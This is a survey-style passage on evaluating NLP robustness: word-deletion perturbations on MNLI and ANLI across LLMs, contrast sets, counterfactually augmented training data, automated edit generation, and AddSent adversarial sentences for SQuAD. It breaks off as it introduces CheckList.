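Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the deletions with eight LLMs alongside fine-tuned encoders. Of their 19 perturbations, some delete one or two word classes, some keep only certain classes, and others shuffle the words, swap the two sentences or remove the premise. They ran four open models themselves and accessed the other four through their providers, testing most of those four on ten of the perturbations.

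To compare systems that start from different scores, they calculate the share of above-chance performance that each one retains:

R = 100 × (score after perturbation − chance)/(score before − chance)

RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MNLI and 72.8% with nouns removed. R is the percentage of above-chance accuracy that a system keeps, so it is 100% if accuracy doesn't drop and zero if accuracy falls to chance. Chance is 33.3% with three labels, so RoBERTa's R is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3)/(87.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.5/54.5, or about 72%.

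The table shows R after noun deletion. RTE is an older, smaller inference dataset with two labels. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

| System | MNLI (%) | RTE (%) | ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 19 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 30 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 40 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 40 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 48 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 37 | 25 |
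| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 29 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 17 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43 | 34 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly retains more on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Model size makes little difference on MNLI, where the two OLMo models, trained on the same data, retain 68% and 70%.

Part of the contrast arises because R depends on how far above chance a model starts. The larger OLMo loses similar amounts on MNLI (17.5 points) and the third ANLI round (about 19.5). But it starts 57.5 points above chance on MNLI and only 23.5 above on that ANLI round, so it retains 70% of its margin on MNLI and 17% on the ANLI round. On the first ANLI round it loses much more, 31.5 points.

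ANLI examples also contain more nouns. According to *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), ANLI passages average about 56 words, compared with about 20 for MNLI premises. Based on these lengths and the deletion counts from 2021, removing the nouns deletes roughly 28% of the words in an MNLI pair, 43% in the first two ANLI rounds and 33% in the third. The number of missing words can't be the whole explanation for the results. If it were the main cause, retention in the third round should be much closer to MNLI's, but it is only 13% and 17% for the two OLMo models.

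The effect of deleting words also depends on what the items are about. Without numbers, the open models retain 96% to 98% on MNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI. Nie and colleagues had found that about a third of the items in ANLI's first two rounds involve reasoning about quantities, dates or ages. Deleting adverbs does more harm on MNLI, where the models retain 73% to 77%, than on ANLI, where they retain 82% to 84%. This fits the earlier finding that negation is an important cue in MNLI, since adverbs include "never" and, in standard tagging schemes, "not".

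### When one answer takes over

LLMs also give the same answer more often when the text is damaged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of intact MNLI items and to 87% of items with the nouns removed. By ordinary accuracy, it retains only 22% of its above-chance performance. But a model that mostly gives one answer may still lean slightly towards the right label on each item, and ordinary accuracy does not measure this.

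Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore use centred accuracy. For each perturbation, they average the model's score for each answer over all items, then subtract that average before choosing the highest score. For example, the average log-probabilities might be −0.2 for neutral, −2.1 for contradiction and −2.8 for entailment. If the model's scores on one item are −0.5, −1.1 and −2.8, its ordinary answer is neutral. After subtraction, the scores are −0.3, +1.0 and 0, so the centred answer is contradiction. This corrects a constant bias towards particular answers without using the correct answers.

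By this measure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro retains 49%, the figure in the table. Answer scores were unavailable for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, so their figures use ordinary accuracy and may be too low.

Centred accuracy is the better measure of how much information the damaged text still gives the model, but it doesn't reflect the model's behaviour as well, since a user would see the uncentred answers. Favouring "neutral" may even be reasonable. Sinha and colleagues point out that a system that could not interpret shuffled sentences could label them all neutral. If a model favours "neutral" because it can no longer determine how the sentences are related, centring removes a sensible response along with the bias.

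### Memorisation or shallow cues

MNLI is years old and widely copied online, so LLMs may have seen its items during training. If they recognise damaged items, they should do better on those they have seen than on those they haven't, and the advantage should be greatest on the most widely copied benchmarks. If they rely on shallow cues, their accuracy after noun deletion should fall less on items that a classifier can solve from the hypothesis alone, whether or not they have seen them, and this advantage should disappear when the deletion removes the cues.

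The table already contains some evidence against memorisation. RoBERTa has the highest retention on MNLI, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute to what it learned from the training pairs rather than to having seen the test items. Every system retains less on RTE than on MNLI, although RTE is older and also part of GLUE.

They also ran three direct checks for exposure:

- They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. At first it succeeded on 43% to 70% of the sentence-pair items, but it was often copying the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the figure fell to 23% to 35%, and was about the same for ANLI as for MNLI.
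- They measured how probable each model found the rarest words in an item, since familiar text tends to contain fewer surprises. The larger OLMo found the first two ANLI rounds the most familiar, and Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern.
- They searched OLMo 2's public training data for runs of 13 tokens (words or parts of words) from the items. They found 72% and 71% of the premises from ANLI's first two rounds, but only 21% of MNLI's. Long hypotheses rarely turned up in either dataset.

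The premises in ANLI's first two rounds come from Wikipedia, so the last two results probably reflect familiarity with the articles. If familiar text made models robust, performance should have dropped less on those two rounds than on MNLI.

The researchers then compared items whose premises they had found in the training data against the remaining items, across four models, four test sets and five perturbations. Only 7 of the 80 differences were statistically distinguishable from zero, where chance alone would produce about four, and they went in both directions. But this test covers only the premises, and a model could memorise an answer only if its training data included the whole item with its label. Too few hypotheses appeared in the training data to test for that. The search also covered only OLMo 2's data, which is an imperfect guide to what OLMo 3 was trained on and a poor one for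 Qwen and Muse Glimmer.

The evidence for shallow cues on MNLI is mixed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis split MNLI as Gururangan and colleagues had split SNLI, counting items as easy if a hypothesis-only classifier labelled them correctly (54.3% of them) and hard otherwise. When nouns were removed, accuracy fell less on the easy items than on the hard ones, by 7.5 points for the larger OLMo, 4.0 for the smaller and 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B. When only nouns and verbs remained, these models' accuracy fell 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items. All three behave as the shallow-cue explanation predicts. The other five models mostly don't, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell 9.2 points more on the easy items when nouns were removed.

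### 368 new items

A cleaner test needs items that cannot be in any model's training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other LLMs write hypotheses in two styles. For the MNLI style, they gave the LLMs MNLI's original instructions and examples from the dataset. For the cue-free style, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

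Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answer. The researchers kept only items on which every label matched the intended answer and nobody reported a problem. This left 168 MNLI-style items, 148 cue-free items and 52 pairs made from different versions of the same Wikipedia article. The table shows R for the first two groups.

| System | No nouns, MNLI style (%) | No nouns, cue-free (%) | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style (%) | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free (%) |
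|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not run | not run |

When nouns are removed, all eight models retain more of their performance on the MNLI-style items. Memorisation can't explain this, because the items are new. When only nouns and verbs remain, all seven models tested retain less on the MNLI-style items. That deletion removes function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"), negation, adjectives and other adverbs.

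The noun result is the stronger of the two. If the premise is "The bridge opened in October" and the hypothesis is "The bridge did not open in October", keeping only nouns and verbs turns the hypothesis into "bridge did open October". This agrees with the premise, so even a person who understood every word would miss the contradiction. Of the MNLI-style contradictions, 39% contain a negation word, compared with none of the cue-free ones, so we would expect some reversal even from a system that used no shallow cues.

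The samples are also small. With about 150 items per style, chance could move each figure by roughly ten points either way, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's four-point difference without nouns means little by itself. The agreement among eight models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same items and any oddity in those items would affect them all.

Most items had only one human label, and LLMs wrote the items in both styles. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypotheses written by LLMs contain cues of their own, and that classifiers trained on one LLM's hypotheses work better on another LLM's hypotheses than on SNLI. The "cue-free" items may therefore contain cues that nobody thought to exclude. The MNLI-trained classifier got 41.9% of them right, somewhat above chance.

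Even so, the new items make memorisation an unlikely main explanation for the robustness on MNLI. They also suggest that cues in the hypothesis explain only part of it. Models retain 37% to 57% on the cue-free items, well above the 14% to 29% that the direct-answer systems retain on ANLI. On MNLI, the open models retained 47% to 70% when the researchers removed just the nouns, but only 17% to 39% when they removed the whole premise. The damaged premise evidently still helped, perhaps through word overlap or pairs like "not all" and "every single".

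Prior knowledge can also make a model look robust. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested six models on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies a passage of evidence with each question. With the evidence removed, the five models also tested on MNLI retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, measured by how well their scores separated "yes" questions from "no" questions. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models probably relied on knowledge of biology rather than cues in the wording.

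The same may be true of ANLI, whose hypotheses often concern people and things with Wikipedia articles. Five of the six models with centred scores retained more of their score on ANLI when the whole premise was removed than when only the nouns were removed from both sentences. A model can still check a hypothesis with its nouns intact against facts from its training.

### The benchmark or the model

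Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that this kind of robustness reflects the benchmark more than the model. The contrast between MNLI and ANLI supports this conclusion, since it appears in systems as different as a fine-tuned RoBERTa and GPT-4o.

Grok 4.7 is the exception, retaining 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though it stands out less than the researchers suggest. They write that every other system retains at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but in their own table Mistral Large 3 retains 36% and 23%. Grok 4.7 is the only one of the eight that reasons before answering, but one model isn't enough to establish that reasoning is the cause. It answered only 400 items per task, so its MNLI figure has a margin of error of at least 13 points either way.

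Training can also change robustness while the benchmark stays the same. Sinha and colleagues retrained RoBERTa to be as unsure as possible about shuffled pairs. Its accuracy on intact MNLI stayed at about 91%, but the share of items with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. A system that gave every shuffled pair the same label would score about as low. Two models with the same benchmark score can therefore respond very differently to damaged text. Differences between the benchmarks explain why accuracy holds up better on MNLI than on ANLI when words are deleted, but the benchmark alone does not determine robustness in general.

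High retention is also a poor measure of whether a model can do without cues, since all eight LLMs scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free items. Researchers can test whether a model relies on a cue when it has both sentences by editing the premise so that the right answer changes, while keeping the hypothesis the same. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, did this with items that a hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and found that RoBERTa generally used the edited premise despite the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and included models that learn from examples in the prompt. Reliance on cues varied with the task and the dataset, and some models still relied on them.

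## Contrast sets: small expert edits that change the right answer

An edit that changes the correct label exposes a system that keeps its old answer. In 2020 Gardner and colleagues proposed that the creators of every new dataset test for this themselves. After finishing the dataset, they would slightly alter items from its test set, usually so that the label changes, without consulting a model. The researchers tried the method on ten existing datasets, from film reviews to grammatical analysis.

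### The labels around one item

A decision boundary separates inputs with one right answer from inputs with another. A contrast set covers only the part of that boundary around one item.

As before, x is the original item (here called the pivot), and x′ and y′ are a nearby item and its right label. With d(x, x′) for the distance between the two items, the local decision boundary around x consists of every item within some small distance ε, together with its right label:

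{(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this collection, typically chosen so that y′ differs from the original label y. A system that answers ŷ to x′ is consistent when

ŷ = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x)

and its answer to x is also right.

The paper gives no formula for d, so the notation looks more exact than it is. Gardner and colleagues let experts judge whether an edited item is similar to the original yet meaningfully different. Two experts could therefore build quite different contrast sets around the same item.

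The edits have to be small so that the new item keeps the original's shallow cues. A rule based on those cues then gives the old answer, which is now wrong.

### Two edits

One film review in IMDb, a dataset of positive and negative reviews, begins with the writer's high hopes for a film that the newspaper had panned. It continues "I was extremely tolerant, and sat through the entire film" and ends with the writer feeling "quite sick". The editors changed only "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy". The review is now positive, although it still mentions the newspaper's bad review.

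The other edit changes whether a prepositional phrase describes a noun or a verb. In "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" describes the talks. In "The clerics demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. Both sentences share the words "demanded talks with", so a parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence) has to use the words that follow to tell them apart.

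### Building the DROP and parsing sets

DROP is a reading test with questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Its paragraphs come from Wikipedia and describe American football games, census results and wars. The crowd workers who wrote the questions left several cues to the answers. For example, the most common answer to "How many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph.

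The editors changed DROP items in three ways:

- They added reasoning steps. Questions about football often had several steps already, so the editors gave the other topics similar questions.
- They reversed part of a question's meaning, for instance by changing "shortest" to "longest", or asked which countries instead of how many.
- They reordered events by changing the question, the passage or the dates.

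The system Gardner and colleagues tested did best on the edits that added steps, even though added steps can make a question harder. Such edits might therefore seem unfair, and Gardner and colleagues warn against introducing new challenges. On a sample of 100 edited items, the system scored 67.5 where the editors had added steps, 53.2 where they had reversed the meaning, and 47.3 where they had reordered events, the edit meant to counter the cue from paragraph order. These are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares words with the right one.

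The parsing set took more searching. One annotator looked through four collections of parsed English sentences for prepositional phrases that could attach to either a noun or a verb. Some prepositions were unusable because they allow only one attachment, as with "of", which always attaches to a noun. The annotator then had to find a new noun phrase that sounded natural and forced the other attachment, and redo the grammatical analysis of that part of the sentence. Only a small fraction of sentences allowed this. The annotator made 150 edits, half moving the attachment from verb to noun and half from noun to verb.

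### Results on the ten datasets

For each dataset, the researchers took a system that was at or near the best of its time and trained it on the original training data. The table shows its scores before and after the edits. The metrics differ between datasets, so scores are comparable only within a row. The last column shows the time per edit, calculated as the reported working hours divided by the number of edits unless the paper gives the figure directly.

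| Dataset and task | Original | Edited | Consistency (%) | Minutes per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP: counting, sorting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 1 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 1 |
| UD English: attaching prepositional phrases | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 10 to 15 |
| NLVR2: true or false statements about photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | 0.5 (text), 2 (image) |
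| ROPES: applying causes and effects to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 4 |
| Quoref: tracking who or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 3 |
| BoolQ: yes or no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 3 |
| MATRES: which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | 4 |
| IMDb: positive or negative reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 7 |
| PERSPECTRUM: arguments for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 3 |

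The parser's consistency of 17.3% is remarkably low given that there are only two reasonable attachments to choose from. The scores imply that it got exactly one version right in about 76% of the pairs. If its successes on the two versions had been unrelated, it would have got both right about 30% of the time. Evidently, it mostly chose the same attachment for a given verb, noun and preposition, whatever came next. A parser of the same design scores 95.7% on a standard benchmark, but that benchmark counts every word in ordinary sentences, so this weakness hardly affects the score. The chosen sentences were hard even before the edits, though. The parser got 64.7% of their attachments right, compared with 79% for prepositions in general.

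A low consistency score is not always so revealing. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) reinterprets these results by judging consistency relative to accuracy. The ROPES system is almost as consistent as the parser but much less accurate, and unrelated errors alone would give it a consistency of roughly 16%. On IMDb, the 77.8% consistency is also about what the two accuracies would predict, so the main finding there is the drop in accuracy from 93.8% to 84.2%.

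### How people did on the same edits

The systems might have failed because the edited items were harder or had wrong labels. To check this on four of the datasets, the researchers answered at least 100 original items and one edit of each. No researcher answered items they had written.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Change for people | Change for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
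| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | −0.4 | −9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | −3.0 | −15.2 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | −6.8 | −15.1 |

On IMDb and ROPES, the human comparison largely rules out faulty or harder items as the cause of the drop. The Quoref result is less clear, because people lost nearly half as much as the system. With samples of around 100, chance could also account for several points either way. Scores fell most on DROP and MC-TACO, by about 24 to 26 points, but the researchers report no human comparison for either. Harder questions could explain part of those drops, especially on DROP, where the editors deliberately added steps.

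### Who should write the edits, and when

Gardner and colleagues want a dataset's creators to write its contrast sets, because they know best which abilities it should test and would struggle to explain this to crowd workers. This can be partly checked on IMDb, because Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had already paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of the same reviews the experts edited. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 88.3% on the crowd's edits and from 93.8% to 84.2% on the experts'. The drop was about twice as large on the experts' edits, yet people still got nearly all of them right. This supports using experts, although it is only one dataset.

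The researchers also recommend publishing the contrast set together with the dataset. If it comes later, other people may already have designed systems around the benchmark and drawn conclusions from it, and the known weaknesses of existing systems may influence whoever writes the edits. Publishing early also makes the dataset's creators state in advance what would satisfy them that a system has the intended ability. The researchers created all ten of their own contrast sets for datasets that were already published, which they consider second best but still worthwhile.

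Passing a contrast set, like passing any set of planned edits, proves little, because experts can label only some of the items near each pivot. Ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

The paper estimates one to three minutes per edit for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 items, which it rounds to about a person-week. IMDb's 588 edits took longer, about 70 hours or seven minutes each, because reviews are long and the edited version has to stay coherent. A thousand parsing edits would take 170 to 250 hours.

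Gardner and colleagues argue that a contrast set doesn't have to be as large as the benchmark, only large enough to support a conclusion about the system. With 150 pairs, chance could move the parser's 17.3% consistency by about six points either way, which is too little to change the conclusion about the parser. Telling two similar systems apart would take many more items.

### Training on the same kind of edit

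The reviews that crowdworkers edited were meant mainly for training. Kaushik and colleagues use the term "counterfactually augmented data" for a dataset that combines original items with label-changing edits. They had workers edit about 2,400 film reviews and 2,500 SNLI pairs, and paid $0.65 per edit and $0.15 for each check of an SNLI label, for a total of $10,778. Workers spent about five minutes on a review and four on a sentence.

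Contrast sets are meant to cancel shallow cues. In the original reviews, "horror" tends to go with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones. An editor who reverses the verdict on a horror film has no reason to remove the word "horror", so across the original and edited reviews it appears equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either.

This worked well for sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half edited. The mixed data raised its accuracy on edited reviews from 86.1% to 95.1% and lowered it on original ones from 90.2% to 88.5%. Accuracy also rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts.

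For natural language inference, the benefit mostly disappeared when the training sets were the same size. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared RoBERTa models trained on 8,300 original and edited pairs with models trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The two did about equally well on MNLI. The models trained on edited data did worse when hypotheses had the phrase "and false is not true" added, which contains a negative word but doesn't change the meaning. They did better than models trained on only the 1,700 original pairs, so the edits helped somewhat, but ordinary new pairs helped as much. Huang and colleagues also cite a study of BoolQ by Khashabi and co-authors, in which edited data did no better than ordinary data unless an edit cost less than a new question.

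Edited text is less varied, since most of each item stays the same. The edited dataset contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, showed that a model trained on edited pairs can also learn to ignore useful words that the edits leave unchanged. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and an editor turns "The two children are eating" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on such pairs learns that verbs matter, but because "two" appears in both versions with opposite labels, it learns to ignore numbers, just as it learns to ignore "horror". It will then miss the contradiction in "The three children are eating".

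They worked this out for a simple linear model. Let the vector μᵣ represent how strongly the reliable features differ between the labels, scaled to length 1, and let μᵣ₁ be the part of it that belongs to the features people edit. If the shallow cue is as strong as the reliable features and all the features vary equally, then training on edits gives a larger error than using no edits whenever

‖μᵣ₁‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77

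So the edits have to cover about three quarters of the reliable signal before they help. RoBERTa, which isn't linear, behaved similarly. After training on SNLI edits that only inserted words, it got 79.3% of new insertion edits right but only 55.0% of edits involving negation. Training on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data gave about 69% on the negation edits. Accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He mixed more types of edit into a training set of fixed size. They also found that the crowdworkers' edits had strengthened two known cues in SNLI, word overlap and negation.

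Less rigid edits may help with training. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely while reversing their sentiment, and in some settings training on these rewrites worked better than training on the manual edits. This doesn't count against contrast sets as tests, and Huang and colleagues still recommend such edits for evaluation, where an edit's narrowness matters less because no system learns from it.

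### Edits written by a grammar

Gardner and colleagues doubted that software could write contrast sets. Replacing words or paraphrasing is easy to automate, but editing an item so that its right answer changes usually "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task". They suggested automating the easy edits and leaving the others to people.

Later that year, Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, tried to avoid the need for such a model by using a hand-written grammar of English. Their program analyses a sentence with the grammar, changes the resulting representation of its meaning (from present to future, for example), and generates every sentence the grammar allows for the new meaning. GPT-2 then picks the most natural one. The program can also form passives, questions and negations, add "may", swap subject and object, and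 produce sentences like "It is Alice who is driving a car". It transformed both sentences in only about 20% of SNLI and MNLI pairs.

The grammar can't determine the new label, so Li and colleagues wrote rules for it. If the premise becomes "Alice may be driving a car", the label becomes neutral, because nothing follows from a possibility. The label also becomes neutral if one sentence moves to the past and the other to the future. The researchers acknowledge that the rules have exceptions, since "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating". Three experts checked 100 pairs and agreed with the label for 92% of the edits meant to preserve it, but only 76% of those meant to change it.

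RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI pairs fell from 90.9% to 15.1% when "may" was added to the premise. After training on similar edits, it scored 99.1%. The experts had rejected about a quarter of the labels on label-changing edits, so a score that high suggests that RoBERTa had learned the labelling rule rather than what the sentences meant. Li and colleagues concede that the model may have memorised the trick. The grammar automated the editing, but the new labels gave systems a new shallow cue, since a system that always answered "neutral" would score 100% on the pairs with "may" added.

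### Edits written by language models

LLMs have removed most of the labour of writing edits, and on older tasks their edits often have the intended label, but people still need to check them.

Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite the hypotheses of 1,500 SNLI test items, once to fit each of the two other labels. This produced 3,000 edits in 90 minutes. ELECTRA-small, a small fine-tuned encoder, scored 89.0% on the SNLI test set and 83.2% on the edits. Lin gave each edit the label he had asked Gemini to produce. He reviewed 10% of the edits by hand and was satisfied, but gives no error rate, so wrong labels could account for some of the 5.8-point drop.

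How often a model's edit changes the label depends heavily on the task. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families write edits meant to change the label, by two methods, and asked 90 people to label a sample. The participants judged that every sampled SNLI edit had changed the label, compared with 62% to 87% of edits for news topics and 42% to 73% for the sentiment of film reviews, depending on the model and method.

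Using another model to check the edits didn't solve this. The best type of judge differed from the human results by 22.8 percentage points on average. On sentiment, the judges mostly counted more edits as successful than people did, so an automatic check would have let failed edits through. The human labellers agreed only moderately with each other, so many of the edits were probably ambiguous.

An edit can also be correctly labeled but too easy to reveal anything. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) found that systems often scored higher on contrast sets written by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the original test set. It suggests using LLM-written edits to find roughly where a system fails, then having people write more edits for those cases. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) avoids model-written text by assembling contrast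 sets from existing questions.

These writers and judges are older models. Current LLMs are much better, and those tested on new inference items in 2026 got at least 93% right. Some models can therefore already do a task like SNLI, and they can reasonably write tests for a weaker system such as ELECTRA-small. But the original objection still applies when the system under test is a leading LLM, because the model that writes or checks the edits may share its weaknesses.

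Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found good evidence of shared weaknesses in a related kind of test. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which should be acceptable. A language model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. They had three recent LLMs (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) check the labels of 348 English and 1,693 Quebec French pairs that native speakers had already judged.

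When they had to choose the better sentence, the LLMs agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the English pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Yet they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label people rejected, while a single person caught 47%. These detection rates are rough because there were only 19 such pairs. Most labels are right, so a checker that nearly always accepts them looks accurate even if it misses most of the faulty ones. On the French pairs, the LLMs caught 38% to 46% of the faulty labels, and a single person caught 50%.

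The LLMs also flagged good pairs, and these tended to be harder for smaller models. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller open models on the pairs whose labels people supported. When Gemini rated each sentence separately, the models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs it flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random. Repeating the test in Dutch gave a smaller effect in the same direction.

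Minimal pairs test grammar, and the open models had at most nine billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in contrast sets for leading LLMs. But an LLM used to filter a contrast set could also remove valid edits because they are difficult for models. Tang and Qu recommend sending the items an LLM rejects to human judges instead of deleting them.

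## Perturbations written as rules: added sentences, CheckList and dialects

An expert edit takes minutes to write and works for only one item. A rule such as "replace each adjective with its antonym" takes longer to write, but a program can then apply it to every item in a benchmark and reuse it on others. Researchers have used rules to add misleading sentences to reading passages, to insert typos and negations, and to turn standard English into dialects. The labour saved depends on how much of the output people still have to check.

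### A misleading sentence

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and each answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a final sentence to the paragraph that seems to answer the question but doesn't. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. When the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added, a system that had answered correctly changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

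Their method, AddSent, has four steps. They illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question so that the new sentence can't answer the original one. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list of 26. Here it is "Central Park".
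3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the changed question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the grammar, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

AddSent then tries the surviving sentences on the system under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The average F1 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on a sample of 1,000 questions. The four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely took 96.6% of their wrong answers from the added sentence.

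AddSent is partly an adversarial search, because it chooses the sentence that hurts each system most. A second version, AddOneSent, gives every system the same randomly chosen sentence, as a planned perturbation would. The sixteen systems average 46.6 on it, so about three quarters of the drop remains without the search. AddOneSent also allows a fairer comparison with people, because anyone scored on their worst answer to up to five versions of a question will lose points through ordinary slips. The human score fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent but only to 89.2 under AddOneSent.

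*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) examined 100 of these items with a newer system and measured how much each word of the question contributed to the answer. The added sentence misled the system when it changed a meaningful word that the system gave little or no weight. For example, a system that largely ignored "ABC" would have trouble rejecting a sentence about NBC as irrelevant.

Jia and Liang also trained one system on sentences from the first three steps, leaving out the crowd workers because of the cost. Its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they changed the list of fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph, the score fell to 39.2. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. The rule had created a new shallow cue, as adding "may" to premises did in Li and colleagues' grammar-based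 edits.

### Old failures and current systems

Many later papers cited the AddSent result as evidence about neural networks in general. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects that the systems of 2017 were much weaker than those that followed. He gives these F1 scores:

| System | Year | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
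| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Error on both adversarial sets had roughly halved in two years, but an award-winning 2020 paper still cited Jia and Liang to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also sampled ten analyses of pretrained language models presented at a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after summer 2019. Anyone who surveys this literature will compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of older ones.

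He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it. He argues that researchers who exaggerate weaknesses lose credibility with the people who deploy these systems and leave others unprepared for systems that work well.

Bowman is right about the citations, but the weakness persisted in 2019, when XLNet lost 20 points on AddSent and 12 on AddOneSent. It also persisted in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 models, including the largest, scored substantially lower on Jia and Liang's items and on another adversarial version of SQuAD than on ordinary SQuAD. The same models showed no such gap on a set of paraphrase pairs that the previous generation had handled poorly. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors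 in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports a related test in which adding four misleading paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 score by 14 points. By Bowman's rule, these results are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would perform, because the models tested are now well behind the best.

### CheckList

AddSent tests one weakness in one kind of task. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced CheckList, which borrows from software testing to provide a general method for finding weaknesses. The tester draws up a grid in which each row is a capability, such as vocabulary, negation or recognising names, and each column is a type of test. The table gives one test of each type for a commercial system that classifies the sentiment of short texts.

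| Test type | Capability | Example | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Negation | "I can't say I recommend the food" is negative | 76.4 |
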